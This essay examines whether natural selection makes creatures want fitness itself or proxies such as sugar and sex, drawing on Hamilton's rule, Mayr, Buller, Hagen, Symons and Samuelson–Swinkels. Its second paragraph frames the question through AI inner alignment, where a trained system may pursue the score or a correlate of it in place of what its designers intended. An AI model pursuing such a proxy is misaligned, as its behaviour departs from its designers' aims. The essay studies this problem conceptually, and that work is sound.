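# Does selection for fitness produce a desire for fitness? What an adaptation is for and what its bearer wants

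## Fitness, function and motive

A couple who use contraception want sex but, on this occasion, not a child. Humans evolved sexual desire because acting on it led to children over many generations, and the couple are trying to prevent that effect. How general is this situation? Natural selection favours traits that raise reproductive success. It might therefore produce creatures that want reproductive success, or creatures that want other things (food, sex, status, the welfare of their young) that led to it in the past.

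AI researchers care about the answer because training also selects behaviour by a measured objective. A system that scores well may pursue the score, what its designers meant by the score, or something else that happened to accompany high scores. Researchers distinguish outer alignment, the match between the objective and what the designers want, from inner alignment, the match between the objective and what the trained system pursues. Human evolution is a common example of inner alignment failing.

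### Selection, fitness and adaptation

Natural selection takes place when the members of a population differ in some trait, their offspring tend to inherit the difference, and the difference causes some of them to leave more offspring than others. If lightning happens to kill the dark moths in a wood and spare the pale ones, pale moths become more common, but this is not selection, because their colour did not cause them to survive. The anthropologist Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, objects to colleagues who equate selection with any difference in reproduction, whether or not a difference in design caused it.

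Fitness is the expected contribution to later generations of an animal with a given trait, averaged over the accidents that befall individuals. Symons borrows the biologist Alan Grafen's definition of it as "the number of offspring that a given design of animal will on average produce". A healthy bird that dies in a storm without offspring can still have had high fitness, because its death was bad luck.

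An adaptation is a trait that selection built up or kept because it raised its bearers' fitness, so calling a trait an adaptation is a claim about its history. If the human taste for sugar is an adaptation, then our ancestors varied in how much they liked sweet things, part of that variation was genetic, and those with the stronger liking left more descendants because of what it led them to eat. Biologists call a trait "adaptive" if it raises fitness in present conditions, and Symons argues that the taste for sugar is an adaptation whether or not it is currently adaptive.

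### Counting relatives

An animal's genes can reach later generations without passing through its own offspring. A sister's chicks carry many of the same genes, so a trait that leads a bird to feed them can spread even if the feeding costs the bird some chicks of its own. Inclusive fitness takes this into account: it adds to an animal's own reproduction the effects it has on the reproduction of relatives, each weighted by relatedness. In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when selection favours help of this kind. The condition, now known as Hamilton's rule, is

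*rb* > *c*

Here *c* is the cost to the helper and *b* the benefit to the recipient, both in units of reproduction, and *r* is their relatedness, which is roughly how much more they share genes than two random members of the population would. It is a half between full siblings and an eighth between first cousins. *Adopting kin enhances inclusive fitness in asocial red squirrels* (Gorrell, McAdam and colleagues, 2010) retells the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane's remark that he would not lay down his life for a brother, but would for two brothers or eight cousins, the numbers at which the benefit, weighted by relatedness, exactly equals the cost.

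Few field studies have measured all three quantities. *Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits* (Hatchwell, Gullett and Adams, 2014) reports them for a small songbird in a Sheffield valley, where the study had run since 1994. Every bird there tries to breed, and predators destroy most of the nests. A pair that fails early in the season tries again. After a late failure, some birds, mostly males, feed the chicks at another pair's nest, often a relative's.

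The average relatedness of a helper to the brood was only 0.16. Each extra helper raised a male fledgling's chance of surviving to join the breeding population by 6.2 percentage points, or 0.292 additional male recruits over an average brood. The father, whose relatedness to the helper averaged 0.20, also gained a little, because having less feeding to do made him more likely to survive the year. These gains must be weighed against the helper's own loss, which was an estimated drop of 0.23 in its chance of surviving to the next season, multiplied by its prospects of producing a male recruit in that season (0.26) and its relatedness to its own brood (0.48).

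Benefit: (0.16 × 0.292) + (0.20 × 0.0062) = 0.0479

Cost: 0.23 × 0.26 × 0.48 = 0.0287

On the central estimates, the benefit exceeds the cost by about 67%, so the rule holds. But the 95% interval for additional recruits runs from 0.11 to 0.53, and at 0.11 the benefit would fall to about 0.019, below the cost. The survival cost is also an inference. In the raw figures, helpers survived at a higher rate than birds that had a relative to help but didn't (0.56 against 0.24). Hatchwell and colleagues had to argue that the birds that didn't help were weaker to begin with before they could estimate how much helping reduced a strong bird's survival. Still, helping relatives clearly matters to a bird's genetic contribution. In an earlier count that they cite, only 70 of 228 birds that lived to breed made any genetic contribution to the next generation, and 15 of those 70 did so through helping alone.

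*The inclusive fitness controversy* presents the rule as a condition on population statistics: a trait increases by natural selection if and only if *rb* − *c* is greater than zero. In its most general form the rule covers all natural selection, including cases with no relatedness, which is one reason biologists still argue about how much it explains. For the question of motives, the important point is that *r*, *b* and *c* describe a population of tits over many seasons, and no individual tit has to know them.

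### What a trait is for

The function of a trait is the effect that explains why selection kept it, and most of a trait's effects don't explain this. A heart, for example, pumps blood and also makes a thumping sound. Ancestors whose hearts pumped better left more descendants, but the sound made no difference to how many they left, so the heart's function is to pump blood.

Function in this sense can differ from present benefit, and counting offspring is a poor way to discover a trait's function. Symons gives the example of fever. Even if fever's function is to fight infection and it does so, the animals with the highest fevers may well have fewer young than animals with none, because the animals with none were never ill.

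Natural selection has no purpose, although saying what a trait is "for" suggests that someone intended it. Mayr (1961) wrote in *Cause and Effect in Biology* that an individual's behaviour can be purposive but "natural selection is definitely not". The same paper gave biologists their standard distinction between proximate and ultimate causes. Its example was a warbler at Mayr's summer place in New Hampshire that set off south on the night of 25 August. The proximate causes were the shortening days, which had made the bird ready to migrate, and a mass of cold air that came through that day. The ultimate causes, which have a history of selection behind them, were that the warbler eats insects and would starve in a New Hampshire winter, and that it had inherited a genetic constitution that responds to such cues. A screech owl nesting beside it had no such constitution and stayed where it was.

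A proximate explanation describes the mechanisms by which an animal works, and an ultimate explanation describes how such an animal evolved. The two do not compete, though biologists have often argued as if they did. Mayr quotes the physiologist Jacques Loeb, who contrasted the old view that a tadpole's legs are an adaptation to life on land with the discovery that feeding a tadpole thyroid gland makes its legs grow at any age. Both can be true, because the thyroid explains how the legs grow and life on land explains why there are frogs whose thyroids have this effect.

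Two years after Mayr, Niko Tinbergen, a founder of ethology (the biological study of behaviour), set out four questions to ask about a behaviour. Verhulst and Bolhuis (2010) trace three of them, on causation, survival value and evolution, to Julian Huxley. Tinbergen added ontogeny, the development of the behaviour within one lifetime. Causation and ontogeny belong on the mechanistic side of Mayr's distinction, and survival value and evolution belong on the other.

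The tits can serve for all four. Why does a long-tailed tit feed another pair's chicks?

- Causation: its own nest has failed too late in the season for another attempt, and it recognises the calls of a relative.
- Development: it learned to tell those calls apart as it grew up.
- Survival value: its help adds recruits who share enough of its genes to repay the cost.
- Evolution: this is the least certain answer. Birds were presumably feeding their own chicks before any fed those of others, and comparisons between species link cooperative breeding to low promiscuity, which keeps the members of a family closely related.

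Relatedness helps explain the survival value of helping, but the immediate causes are only calls and the loss of a nest. These cues are linked to kinship loosely enough that a substantial proportion of helpers feed unrelated chicks, and Hatchwell and colleagues found no fitness gain to those helpers.

### Wanting, and wanting for its own sake

A motive is a state of a creature that represents a goal and helps to cause its behaviour, so motives belong with causation. Many useful mechanisms are not motives. The narrowing of the pupil in bright light has a function, but nothing in the reflex represents a goal. Mayr's "purposive" is broader than "motive" because he applied it to anything that runs on a program, including computers. People certainly have motives in the narrower sense, but whether tits do is open to question.

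An intrinsic desire is a desire for something for its own sake, and an instrumental desire is a desire for something as a means to something else. A man with toothache wants to get to the chemist because he wants painkillers, and he wants painkillers because he wants the pain to stop. If the pain stops on the way there, he goes home. His wish to reach the chemist was instrumental, so it ended when the pain did. His wish to be free of pain did not depend on a further wish. Many desires are mixed (people run for their health and also because they like running), but a good test is to take away the further goal and see what remains. This test also works for animals, which can't be asked what they want.

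A fitness-seeking motivation, then, would be an intrinsic desire for reproductive success itself. It need not be conscious.

Biologists and philosophers use the word "ultimate" differently, which causes confusion. Biologists use "ultimate cause", as Mayr did, to mean an evolutionary cause. Philosophers use "ultimate desire" to mean an intrinsic one, a desire for something for its own sake. A mother may have an ultimate desire, in the philosophers' sense, that her daughter be happy, and that desire may have an ultimate explanation, in the biologists' sense, in the spread of her ancestors' genes. It doesn't follow that she ultimately wants to spread her genes, because that inference switches from the biologists' sense of the word to the philosophers'.

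### Three claims about what creatures want

Much of the dispute over evolution and motives comes from running together three claims that need different evidence.

One view is that creatures represent fitness in their minds and want it. Symons quotes two researchers on Tibetan polyandry (the marriage of one woman to several men), who took the central Darwinian prediction to be that people are "endeavouring consciously or unconsciously to optimize their reproductive success". If this were literally true, people would drop any pursuit once they learned that it no longer led to descendants, just as a man with toothache would drop a trip to the chemist once he learned that it wouldn't relieve his pain.

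A more modest claim is that creatures behave as if they wanted fitness, whatever goes on inside them. Red squirrels in the Yukon seem to fit this claim. In 19 years and 2,230 litters, Gorrell and colleagues recorded five adoptions of orphans whose ancestry they knew. The adopting female was a relative every time, and by their estimates *rb* exceeded *c* every time. Two other litters were orphaned with a nursing relative close by who did not adopt, and there the estimate of *rb* − *c* was negative, at −0.0217. But five cases are not many, and in two of them the estimated gain was 0.0002, which is too small to rely on. More importantly, nobody knew how the squirrels recognise their relatives. The researchers guessed that a female recognises the mother while the mother is still alive, which she could do without any concept of descendants.

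It is easy to mistake the modest claim for the strong one. Symons quotes the anthropologist Robin Dunbar's suggestion that the variety of social systems within a species might express a single underlying rule such as "Maximize the number of offspring you rear to maturity". The rule is an as-if claim if it only summarizes how animals behave. Symons took it as a description of the machinery behind the behavior, and replied that such a rule would be like a chess program consisting only of the instruction to win.

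The remaining claim is that creatures want things that used to promote fitness. Evolutionary psychologists hold a version of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Psychology*, they think selection shaped behaviour through psychological mechanisms that helped our ancestors survive and reproduce but may no longer do so. The same entry reports a broad consensus among philosophers of biology that evolutionary psychology is deeply flawed. But evolutionary psychologists also make other claims, notably that the mind consists of many special-purpose programs, and one can accept that people want sweetness and sex for their own sakes without accepting those claims.

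In a stable environment, a creature that wants things that promote fitness, such as sex, will also behave as if it wanted fitness itself, so an observer will struggle to tell which it wants. The difference shows when something breaks the old connection, as contraception does between sex and children. Symons observes that most people in modern industrial societies choose to have many fewer children than they know they could have. They know this because they can see couples of ordinary means, much like themselves, with very large families. This is evidence against the claim that people in these societies behave even as if they wanted fitness. It also suggests that if they want fitness at all, they want other things more.

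## Why a function is not a motive

A behaviour that selection kept because it led to offspring need not come from a desire for offspring. Saying that animals do it "in order to" have offspring makes it easy to conclude that they want offspring. The psychologist Buss (1990), in *Evolutionary Social Psychology*, calls this inference the "sociobiological fallacy". It confuses a theory of the process that created a mechanism with a theory of what the mechanism is like. To take his example, people have sweat glands because ancestors with working glands left more descendants than those without, but the glands only cool the body.

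It is easier to mistake a function for a motive in minds than in sweat glands, because minds do contain goals. Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, call this a "seductive error" and suggest a cause. Some psychological mechanisms represent a state of the world and adjust behaviour until the world matches it. Selection also works by feedback, because designs that reproduce well become more common, so it can look like another mechanism with a goal. People then confuse the two and attribute evolution's "goal" to the organism. Even physicists, they note, say that a muon wants to decay, which is harmless as long as everyone remembers that it is a metaphor.

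### Two meanings of "in order to"

The philosopher David Buller set out the error in detail in a 1999 essay, *DeFreuding Evolutionary Psychology*. Hagen's *Response to Buller* reprints the essay and answers it point by point on behalf of evolutionary psychology. Buller's diagnosis rests on two uses of the phrase "in order to". A man goes to the freezer in order to get ice cream, and a male lion kills a lioness's cubs in order to bring her into heat.

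The sentence about the freezer gives a motive. It means that the man had the ice cream in mind and that this thought helped cause him to get up. The sentence about the lion gives a function. It means that killing cubs helped ancestral male lions reproduce, because the mother came into heat and the killer could mate with her. That claim is about those ancestors, and this lion may have no idea that the cubs' deaths will affect their mother. He may simply find strange cubs intolerable.

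The phrase also links goals into chains. The man went to the freezer in order to get ice cream in order to satisfy a craving for something sweet. Every link there is a motive, so the craving really is what he was after, and the ice cream was a means to it. Trouble comes when a chain mixes the two meanings. Applied to sex, the argument runs like this:

1. Selection kept sexual desire because it led to children.
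2. So people have sex in order to have children.
3. So, at some level, people want children, and want sex as a means to them.

If the second line is about function, it only repeats the first. The third line follows only if the second is about motives, and the first does not support that reading. Many people sincerely deny that they have sex for the sake of children, so anyone who accepts the third line has to add that the wish is unconscious. Buller thinks Freud has made this addition seem more natural than it should.

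Buller's comparison with the liver shows how odd the reasoning is. Livers contribute to reproductive success, and nobody explains this by supposing that they have reproductive goals. Physiologists explain how filtering waste from the blood helps an animal reproduce by pointing out that an animal with clean blood does better. They don't look for a further, hidden activity of the kidneys that connects filtering to offspring. Minds, unlike livers, have goals, but Buller replies that this is no reason to think the goals are reproductive. A desire for sex can contribute to reproduction through its effects, as filtering does.

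The comparison shows that the inference is invalid, but the conclusion could still be true, because selection could give a creature an intrinsic desire for reproductive success. Evidence that a particular creature has this desire must come from how it thinks and behaves, not from the function of its behaviour.

### Two kinds of hidden process

Buller accepts that much of the mind is hidden from its owner, and he divides the hidden part in two. One part, which he calls the personal unconscious, consists of ordinary motives that happen to be unconscious. Suppose Pat quarrels with Kim without realising that the motive is jealousy of Kim's flirtation with Leslie. If Pat comes to accept that the jealousy is there, Pat must revise an earlier account of what the quarrel was about.

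Other hidden processes lie below the level of the person. The brain works out depth by comparing the images on the two retinas, using information about angles and textures that plays no part in anyone's beliefs or wishes. A person who learns this has no reason to revise their view of why they crossed the road. Buller objects to evolutionary arguments for unconscious motives of the person, but not to evolutionary arguments about processes below that level.

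The distinction matters because processes in a person's brain can track things that affect fitness while the person wants something else. One example is the claim that women prefer men with symmetrical bodies because symmetry is a sign of healthy development, and so of good genes. Buller argues that a mental program for detecting good genes would affect a woman's behaviour only if she also wanted a partner with good genes, since people don't act on information about how to get something they don't want. Hagen replies that the motive is a desire for an attractive partner. The brain's measurement of symmetry helps make a man look attractive to the woman, though she isn't aware of the measurement. Selection explains why symmetrical bodies came to look attractive. Hagen's argument is the stronger one, and it relies on Buller's own distinction.

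Some writers do posit unconscious motives with reproductive goals, however, and Buller poses a dilemma for them. The biologists Robin Baker and Mark Bellis suggested that a man who "accidentally" slips out of a condom may be following an unconscious program for reproduction. If such claims are literal, people ought to be much better at reproducing than they are. Humans are clever, yet condoms usually stay on and few men try to donate sperm. Replacing a single desire for fitness with several desires for its components, such as a mate with good genes or victory over rivals, doesn't help, because people fall short of those too. If the claims are only figurative, like talk of "selfish" genes, then someone has to say what they literally mean.

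The literal half of the dilemma is weaker than it looks. A man who wants to lose weight may still eat cake every evening, and a hidden desire for children might likewise exist and regularly be outweighed by other desires. But Buller also argues that the hidden desire isn't needed to explain behavior. Desires for sex and love, loyalty to those one is close to and concern for one's children already explain what people do, including when they fail to reproduce. A further desire for reproductive success would explain nothing more, and it would raise the new puzzle of why other desires so often outweigh it.

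Buller offers a way to translate talk of unconscious reproductive motives when it is meant figuratively. People who are distressed by signs that a partner may be unfaithful will try harder to keep their partners than people who are indifferent, and will on average succeed more often. In ancestral conditions, this would have meant more help with raising children. One can then say that people are jealous in order to protect their reproductive interests, provided that this only explains why selection favored jealousy over indifference. A jealous man wants to keep his wife, but he need not want her as a means to anything else. Buller holds that every explanation that mentions an unconscious reproductive motive can be rewritten this way without loss to evolutionary psychology.

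### What Hagen concedes

Hagen agrees that inferring motives from functions is an error and that prominent evolutionists have made it. He says they apparently include W. D. Hamilton, though his only source for this is Symons. He calls Baker and Bellis's remarks wrong, and says that he too has used the word "unconscious" awkwardly.

He denies that any of this affects the core of evolutionary psychology. Baker and Bellis made their remarks in passing, and could drop them without changing their main results. Evolutionary psychology, as he understands it, is the study of which features of the mind are adaptations, and it doesn't require dividing the mind into conscious and unconscious parts. He also thinks Buller picked the wrong target, because Symons had spent much of his career attacking this same fallacy. Buller's own footnotes support this, and one quotes Symons in 1979 denying that a husband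 enraged by his wife's affair is "really" promoting the survival of his genes.

Even writers who know that a function is not a motive still talk about unconscious motives. Hagen thinks they are trying to separate motivation from intent. A woman may be strongly motivated to sleep with the best-looking man she can find without intending to obtain good genes for a child. Readers who hear that the attraction has a function often ask whether she intends it, and "unconsciously" is a clumsy way of answering no. This reading of the word is charitable and probably fair in many cases. But "unconscious motive" is a bad label for something that isn't a motive, because a reader who takes it literally will conclude that the woman does want good genes and has hidden this from herself.

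Hagen also defends a more ordinary kind of unconscious motive. He describes three men who are angry with their wives. One says that women should not be out at night, another that his wife broke a promise to cook dinner, and the third that he is jealous of his wife's friendship with another man. Hagen suspects that all three are jealous and that the first two may not fully know it. He thinks it makes no sense to say that an unconscious desire to increase their fitness moves them, but it may well make sense to say that unconscious jealousy does. Buller could hardly object, given what he says about Pat. Yet he ends his essay by saying that human motives are what common sense takes them to be, which is too strong, because people do misjudge their own motives. An observer can discover this from what they say and do, and in the husbands' case the evidence points to jealousy, a familiar motive that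 is not about genes.

### A dispute about infanticide

The psychologists Martin Daly and Margo Wilson wrote in *Homicide* (1988) that evolutionary psychology "is not a theory of motivation". Buller argues that they broke their own rule later in the book. They had surveyed infanticide across cultures and found that when parents kill an infant, doing so almost always raises their own fitness, for instance because the child is unlikely to survive or they lack the means to raise it. The one clear exception was among the Yanomamö, an Amazonian people who forbid a woman to have sex from the time she knows she is pregnant until the child is weaned. Some young couples killed the infant to resume their sex lives sooner. Daly and Wilson said this motive was inconsistent with the predictions of evolutionary theory.

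Buller thinks the case looks paradoxical only to someone who assumes that people want sex as a means to reproduction. Someone who wants a thing only as a means will not destroy the end to get it. But if people want sex for its own sake, and this desire merely tended to produce children in the past, it is not surprising that some pursue it at a child's expense.

Hagen allows that Daly and Wilson may have made a mistake, but he thinks Buller overlooked the question they were asking. The couples had two relevant motives, a desire for sex and a concern for their child. Both can be intrinsic, but that doesn't explain why the desire for sex prevailed. Evolutionary theory seems to predict that parental feeling will usually be stronger when a living infant is at stake, because parents who gave up their infants for the sake of sex would have left fewer descendants.

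Buller is right that the case is no evidence against an evolutionary origin for the desire for sex. Hagen is also right that selection can act on how strong desires are relative to each other, as well as on what they are for, so a surprising ranking needs an explanation. That explanation would have to come from how the two desires work and how the taboo affects them. It would not require a further desire for reproductive success that determines which of them prevails.

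### Fitness strivers and adaptation executors

This exchange reflects an older quarrel among people who study human behaviour in evolutionary terms. One side treats people as fitness strivers, whose behaviour tends to promote their reproductive success whatever their circumstances. The other side, which includes Symons, Tooby, Cosmides and Buss, treats them as adaptation executors, who run mechanisms that promoted fitness in the past. The labels come from the second side, and they make the first view sound cruder than its best statements are. Buss had even heard someone describe human beings as "inclusive fitness maximizing blobs".

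In *Epigenetic Rules and Darwinian Algorithms* (1990), the zoologist Alexander made the case for treating people as fitness strivers. Alexander argued that selection acts on behaviour, and on the underlying mechanisms only through behaviour, so biologists have to study behaviour first, form a view of what it achieves, and only then look for the mechanisms that produce it. Humans can also imagine the outcomes of different actions and compare their benefits and drawbacks, which should allow them to cope with conditions that no ancestor met. Other people were the most important part of the environment in human evolution, and humans still compete and cooperate with one another. Alexander therefore thought that the human environment has changed less since the Pleistocene (which ended about 12,000 years ago) than many suppose.

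The anthropologist Paul Turke made a related argument about consciousness. He described it as a mechanism that combines information from many narrower mechanisms, and said it evolved to deal with the new social situations that human culture keeps creating. If he is right, people should often arrive at behaviour that serves their fitness even in a society unlike any their ancestors knew.

Researchers on this side count offspring. The anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon reported that Yanomamö men who had killed had more children on average than men of the same age who had not, and Turke took this as evidence that striving for a reputation as a fierce man is an adaptation that switches on in the right conditions. The biologist Austin Hughes, whom Tooby and Cosmides quote at the start of their paper, argued that it is "very weak methodologically" to explain present behaviour by past advantages, which,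 unlike present consequences, cannot be measured directly.

Tooby and Cosmides answer that present consequences can't explain why an organism is built as it is, because they come too late. Selection built its mechanisms in past environments, and the present one had no influence on that process. If people today do behave in ways that raise their fitness, that match itself needs explaining, just as the fit between the coastlines of Africa and South America did until geologists explained it by the movement of plates. Their explanation is that people carry mechanisms from the past, and the present happens to resemble the past in the respects those mechanisms depend on.

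Tooby and Cosmides take their main example from the Israeli kibbutzim, where small groups of unrelated children grew up together from infancy and later showed little sexual interest in one another. They attribute this to a mechanism that reduces sexual interest in anyone a person was in close contact with during the first years of life. Among our ancestors those companions were usually brothers and sisters, so the mechanism prevented inbreeding. On a kibbutz it ruled out suitable partners for no benefit. A researcher who assumes that people strive for fitness will look for some advantage in avoiding childhood companions, and with enough ingenuity will find one. On Tooby and Cosmides's account, the behaviour has the same explanation whether it now raises or lowers fitness.

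Symons offers a harsher example from the Efe, hunter-gatherers of the Ituri Forest in central Africa. About half of the men and a third of the women smoke tobacco or cannabis, both recent arrivals there. An Efe smoker may walk four and a half hours to a village, work for two hours and walk back, for a twelve-hour supply. Men who smoke heavily end up poorer, and poorer men are less likely to obtain wives. Symons finds this informative, because the drugs act on machinery that evolved for something else and can help to reveal how it works, whereas someone who expects behaviour to be adaptive would see an anomaly to explain away. Buss makes a similar point about fear, noting that more people are afraid of snakes than of cars, though cars kill far more people in modern surroundings.

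The executors' side also has its own view of what counts as good evidence. Symons remarks that people who step out of the way of trucks probably have more children than people who don't, but that a psychologist would learn nothing about how people see a truck coming by counting their children. That requires experiments on vision and movement. He also lists the evidence that would bear on his own hypothesis that men evolved a preference for women who have recently become fertile and have not yet borne a child. The list includes men's measured arousal at photographs of women of different ages, the effects that cosmetics aim at, observations in brothels, and the effects of brain injuries on sexual preference. He puts the most weight on comparisons across cultures, and he does not include whether men with this preference now have more children.

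He is therefore unconvinced by Turke's interpretation of the Yanomamö figures. Chagnon counted killings, not reputations for fierceness. The count also didn't favour any particular account of the killers' psychology, since the same correlation could arise from a drive to kill, a general wish for status, or a habit of copying successful men.

Alexander replies, fairly, that Symons demanded the study of design but did not himself describe a single design mechanism, and that in each of Symons's examples somebody had observed the behaviour and guessed at its use before anyone asked what mechanism produced it. This is a good defence of starting with behaviour, but it doesn't show that offspring counts reveal motives, since a man who loves his children for their own sake and a man who wants to spread his genes might both raise six.

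The two sides are closer on motives than their labels suggest. Alexander writes that the goals people seek may be only distant correlates of reproductive success. They may seek status because it tends to bring power, which tends to bring wealth, which tends to bring the means to reproduce. Reproductive success may not be among their conscious motives, and they may vehemently deny that they want it. Buller could accept nearly all of this. The remaining dispute is whether these links between status and reproduction are steps in the person's own unconscious reasoning or only facts about what status led to in the past.

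If people want status because they reason that it leads to children, the desire should weaken when status no longer does so, whereas if that link only explains how the desire evolved, the desire should persist. Some who believe people strive for fitness reply that people promote their fitness more effectively when they are unaware of doing so. That might explain why nobody reports such a motive, but it can't explain why people would keep seeking status, with great effort, after it has stopped leading to children.

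### Behaving as if

A biologist can set motives aside and still speak of organisms as though they had goals. Levin and Grafen (2019), in *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*, report that most biologists interested in design have agreed for decades that organisms act as if they were maximising inclusive fitness. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called the general method the intentional stance. His recipe, quoted in *Genetic conflicts and the case for licensed anthropomorphizing*, is to treat the object as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its place in the world and its purpose, and predict that it will do whatever serves those wants.

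Used with care, the method gives exact predictions. Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, work through the case of young organisms that can either compete for a place where they were born or leave and compete elsewhere. They assume that the parents reproduce asexually and then die, which leaves their places vacant. Each young organism leaves with probability *z*, and a proportion *μ* of those that leave die on the way. One that leaves takes this risk, but it also frees a place at home that a relative may win. The effect on its inclusive fitness of a slightly greater tendency to leave has the same sign as

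−*μ* + *r*(1 − *z*)/(1 − *μz*)

The first term is the risk of death. The fraction (1 − *z*)/(1 − *μz*) is the share of competitors at a site that were born there, and so the chance that a native takes the freed place. The factor *r* is the natives' relatedness to the individual that left. Selection favours more leaving when the expression is positive and less when it is negative.

If each site has room for only one parent, all the young born there are copies of one another, so *r* is 1 and the expression equals zero when *z* = 1/(1 + *μ*). If half of those that leave die on the way, two thirds of the young should still leave. Even if nine in ten die, about 53% should leave. The prediction doesn't require any organism to make this calculation, and would hold even for plants scattering seeds. Wild and West describe the organism that leaves as having had a "change of heart", and add that the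 anthropomorphic language is only a device.

Levin and Grafen accept a long-standing criticism of inclusive fitness, that other quantities correctly predict changes in gene frequency in a wider range of models, but they defend it as an approximation that students of social behaviour could hardly do without. *The inclusive fitness controversy* takes a similar position, that the assumptions of inclusive fitness are unlikely to be exactly true of any real population but are approximately true when selection is weak in a particular sense. Biologists also disagree about which quantity organisms appear to maximise, though neither side's answer would show what any organism wants. Lutz Fromhage and colleagues want to replace inclusive fitness with "folk inclusive fitness", which adds in the effects that an individual receives from others. Wild and West object that this counts some offspring twice,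 once for the helper and once for the recipient.

The philosopher Samir Okasha's 2018 book *Agents and Goals in Evolution* is about treating evolved organisms as agents with goals. In a review with the same title, Wilson reports Okasha's conclusion that no theory guarantees that selection maximises fitness, so biologists must justify talk of well-designed organisms case by case, from evidence. Okasha also argues that an organism can be treated as an agent only if its traits evolved because they contributed to a single overall goal, its own fitness. In some flowering plants, for example, genes in the mitochondria (small bodies inside cells that supply energy) make the plant's male parts sterile, which helps those genes spread but makes no sense as a goal of the plant. Wilson replies that human agents also have many conflicting aims, so this kind of unity must be a matter of degree.

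Where the condition is met, Okasha thinks talk of goals reflects real facts about the organism, though usually not psychological ones. One of his examples is a cactus, whose spines serve the "goal" of survival by keeping animals from eating it. This kind of description fits a cactus as well as it fits an ape, so the fact that it fits the ape can't be evidence that the ape has a motive the cactus lacks.

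Symons took from Turke the analogy of a chess program with no instruction except to win. Those who think people strive for fitness can reply that a real chess program consists of many specific instructions, and it still makes sense to say that it tries to win. Somebody playing against Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, would have been foolish to think of it as merely executing instructions. On this view, "adaptation executor" describes how an organism works and "fitness maximiser" describes why it works that way, so the two descriptions are compatible. People in modern surroundings often fail to maximise their fitness, but this is no objection to the view, since Deep Blue was also trying to win the games it lost.

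This is right up to a point. Deep Blue, however, scored each position, with checkmate at the top, and chose its moves by that score, so something inside it represented the result it was heading towards. The two sides disagree about whether anything inside a bird or a person represents descendants in the same way, so the comparison can't settle the question. The point about failure is also too broad. If every failure counts as a mistake by a creature that was really trying to reproduce, then the Efe smoker and the couple with a condom are both maximising their fitness badly, and nothing a person could do would count against the description.

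The two readings predict different moves if the rules change. In giveaway chess, the player who loses all of their pieces wins. A person who wants to win will start giving pieces away once they learn this rule. A program built for ordinary chess, with its scores unchanged, would keep choosing moves that protect its pieces and lead toward checkmate, and it would lose. Describing the program as trying to win predicted its moves very well, but only while checkmate won the game.

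## Why selection builds drives for things other than fitness

A creature that wanted descendants would adapt when its surroundings changed, just as a person who wants to win adapts to giveaway chess as soon as somebody explains the rules. A collection of separate desires lacks this advantage, because each can go out of date. To explain why people nevertheless want things other than descendants, the economists Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) argue in *Information, evolution and utility* that a desire for descendants works best only in a creature that fully understands the causes and probabilities at work in its world, which no animal does.

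### What a forager would have to know

A taste for sugar draws people to ripe fruit and honey, which are rich in the energy our ancestors often lacked. A forager with a sweet tooth finds a patch of berries, tastes one and eats the rest. A forager who was indifferent to sweetness and wanted only to leave descendants would eat the berries only if they believed that doing so led to more descendants, and they would need some way to acquire that belief.

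A forager could learn from experience which foods increase fitness, but the relevant experience arrives very late. The forager tastes a berry's sweetness within a second, but the berry's effect on how many children the forager raises takes decades to appear. By then, some thirty thousand other meals have also affected that number, as have illnesses, accidents and luck, so the forager can't tell which child, if any, exists because of the berry.

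Some dangers give no warning before they kill, so people cannot learn from their own experience to avoid them. Samuelson and Swinkels imagine a swamp where one crossing in 1,000 ends in a fatal snakebite and the walker notices nothing on the other 999. They compare it with a poisonous mushroom that kills two eaters in 1,000 and makes the rest ill. The mushroom is more dangerous, but nearly everyone who eats it survives and learns not to eat it again. Someone who crosses the swamp a thousand times has a 63% chance of dying there, and each safe crossing makes it look safer. Selection should therefore favour a fear of snakes that persists even when a person has reason to think the swamp is safe. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that this is why many people fear snakes and few fear mushrooms.

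One life is also a tiny sample. The following figures are an illustration, not measurements. Suppose that people have two children on average, that a certain food preference adds 0.05 to this, and that the variance in the number of children is 2 with or without it. To learn from experience whether the preference helps, someone would have to compare *n* people who have it with *n* people who don't. The standard error of the difference between the two averages (roughly, how far chance alone tends to shift it) is

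√(2/*n* + 2/*n*) = 2/√*n*

A common threshold for detecting an effect is two standard errors. For the difference of 0.05 to reach it, 4/√*n* must equal 0.05, so *n* is 6,400. Even then, chance would push the observed difference below the threshold about half the time. A forager who lives one life on one diet provides a single observation for one side of the comparison. Watching neighbours would hardly help, because nobody knows the diets and complete families of 12,800 people.

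Selection can spread the preference without anyone making the comparison. Those who have it leave 2.05 offspring where others leave 2, an advantage of 2.5%. In a simple model with asexual reproduction, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by a factor of 1.025 in each generation. For the carriers to go from 1% of the population to 99%, that ratio must rise from 1/99 to 99, which is a factor of 9,801. This takes

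ln 9,801 / ln 1.025 ≈ 372 generations

or a little over 9,000 years at 25 years to a generation. In a population of 100,000, the carriers number 1,000 at the start, so the first seven generations already include more than 6,400 of their lives. Chance matters more when a preference is new, and one with a single carrier would probably die out however useful it was. Sexual reproduction and changing conditions would alter the figures too. But an effect far too small for anyone to notice in a lifetime can still be large enough for selection to spread it.

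Samuelson and Swinkels think mutation is unlikely to produce a forager born knowing that sugar leads to descendants. If some people like carrots a little more than others do, selection will favour whichever strength of liking works best, however complicated the reasons. For people to know those reasons, their genes would have to build a brain that already contained facts about vitamin A, how it affects the body and how health affects births. A summary of what scientists know about nutrition would run to thousands of pages, and Samuelson and Swinkels suspect it would still guide eating less well than taste does.

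The concept of fitness is also hard to build in. Sugar is a molecule that touches the tongue, so genes can build a receptor for it and connect that receptor to whatever makes the animal eat more. A slightly stronger connection is useful straight away. Descendants include individuals who do not exist yet, and biologists worked out inclusive fitness only in 1964. A slight innate desire for descendants would do nothing in a creature that had no idea what descendants were, so selection could not favour it. Selection instead produced a drive for sweetness, a proxy that was correlated with fitness in past environments.

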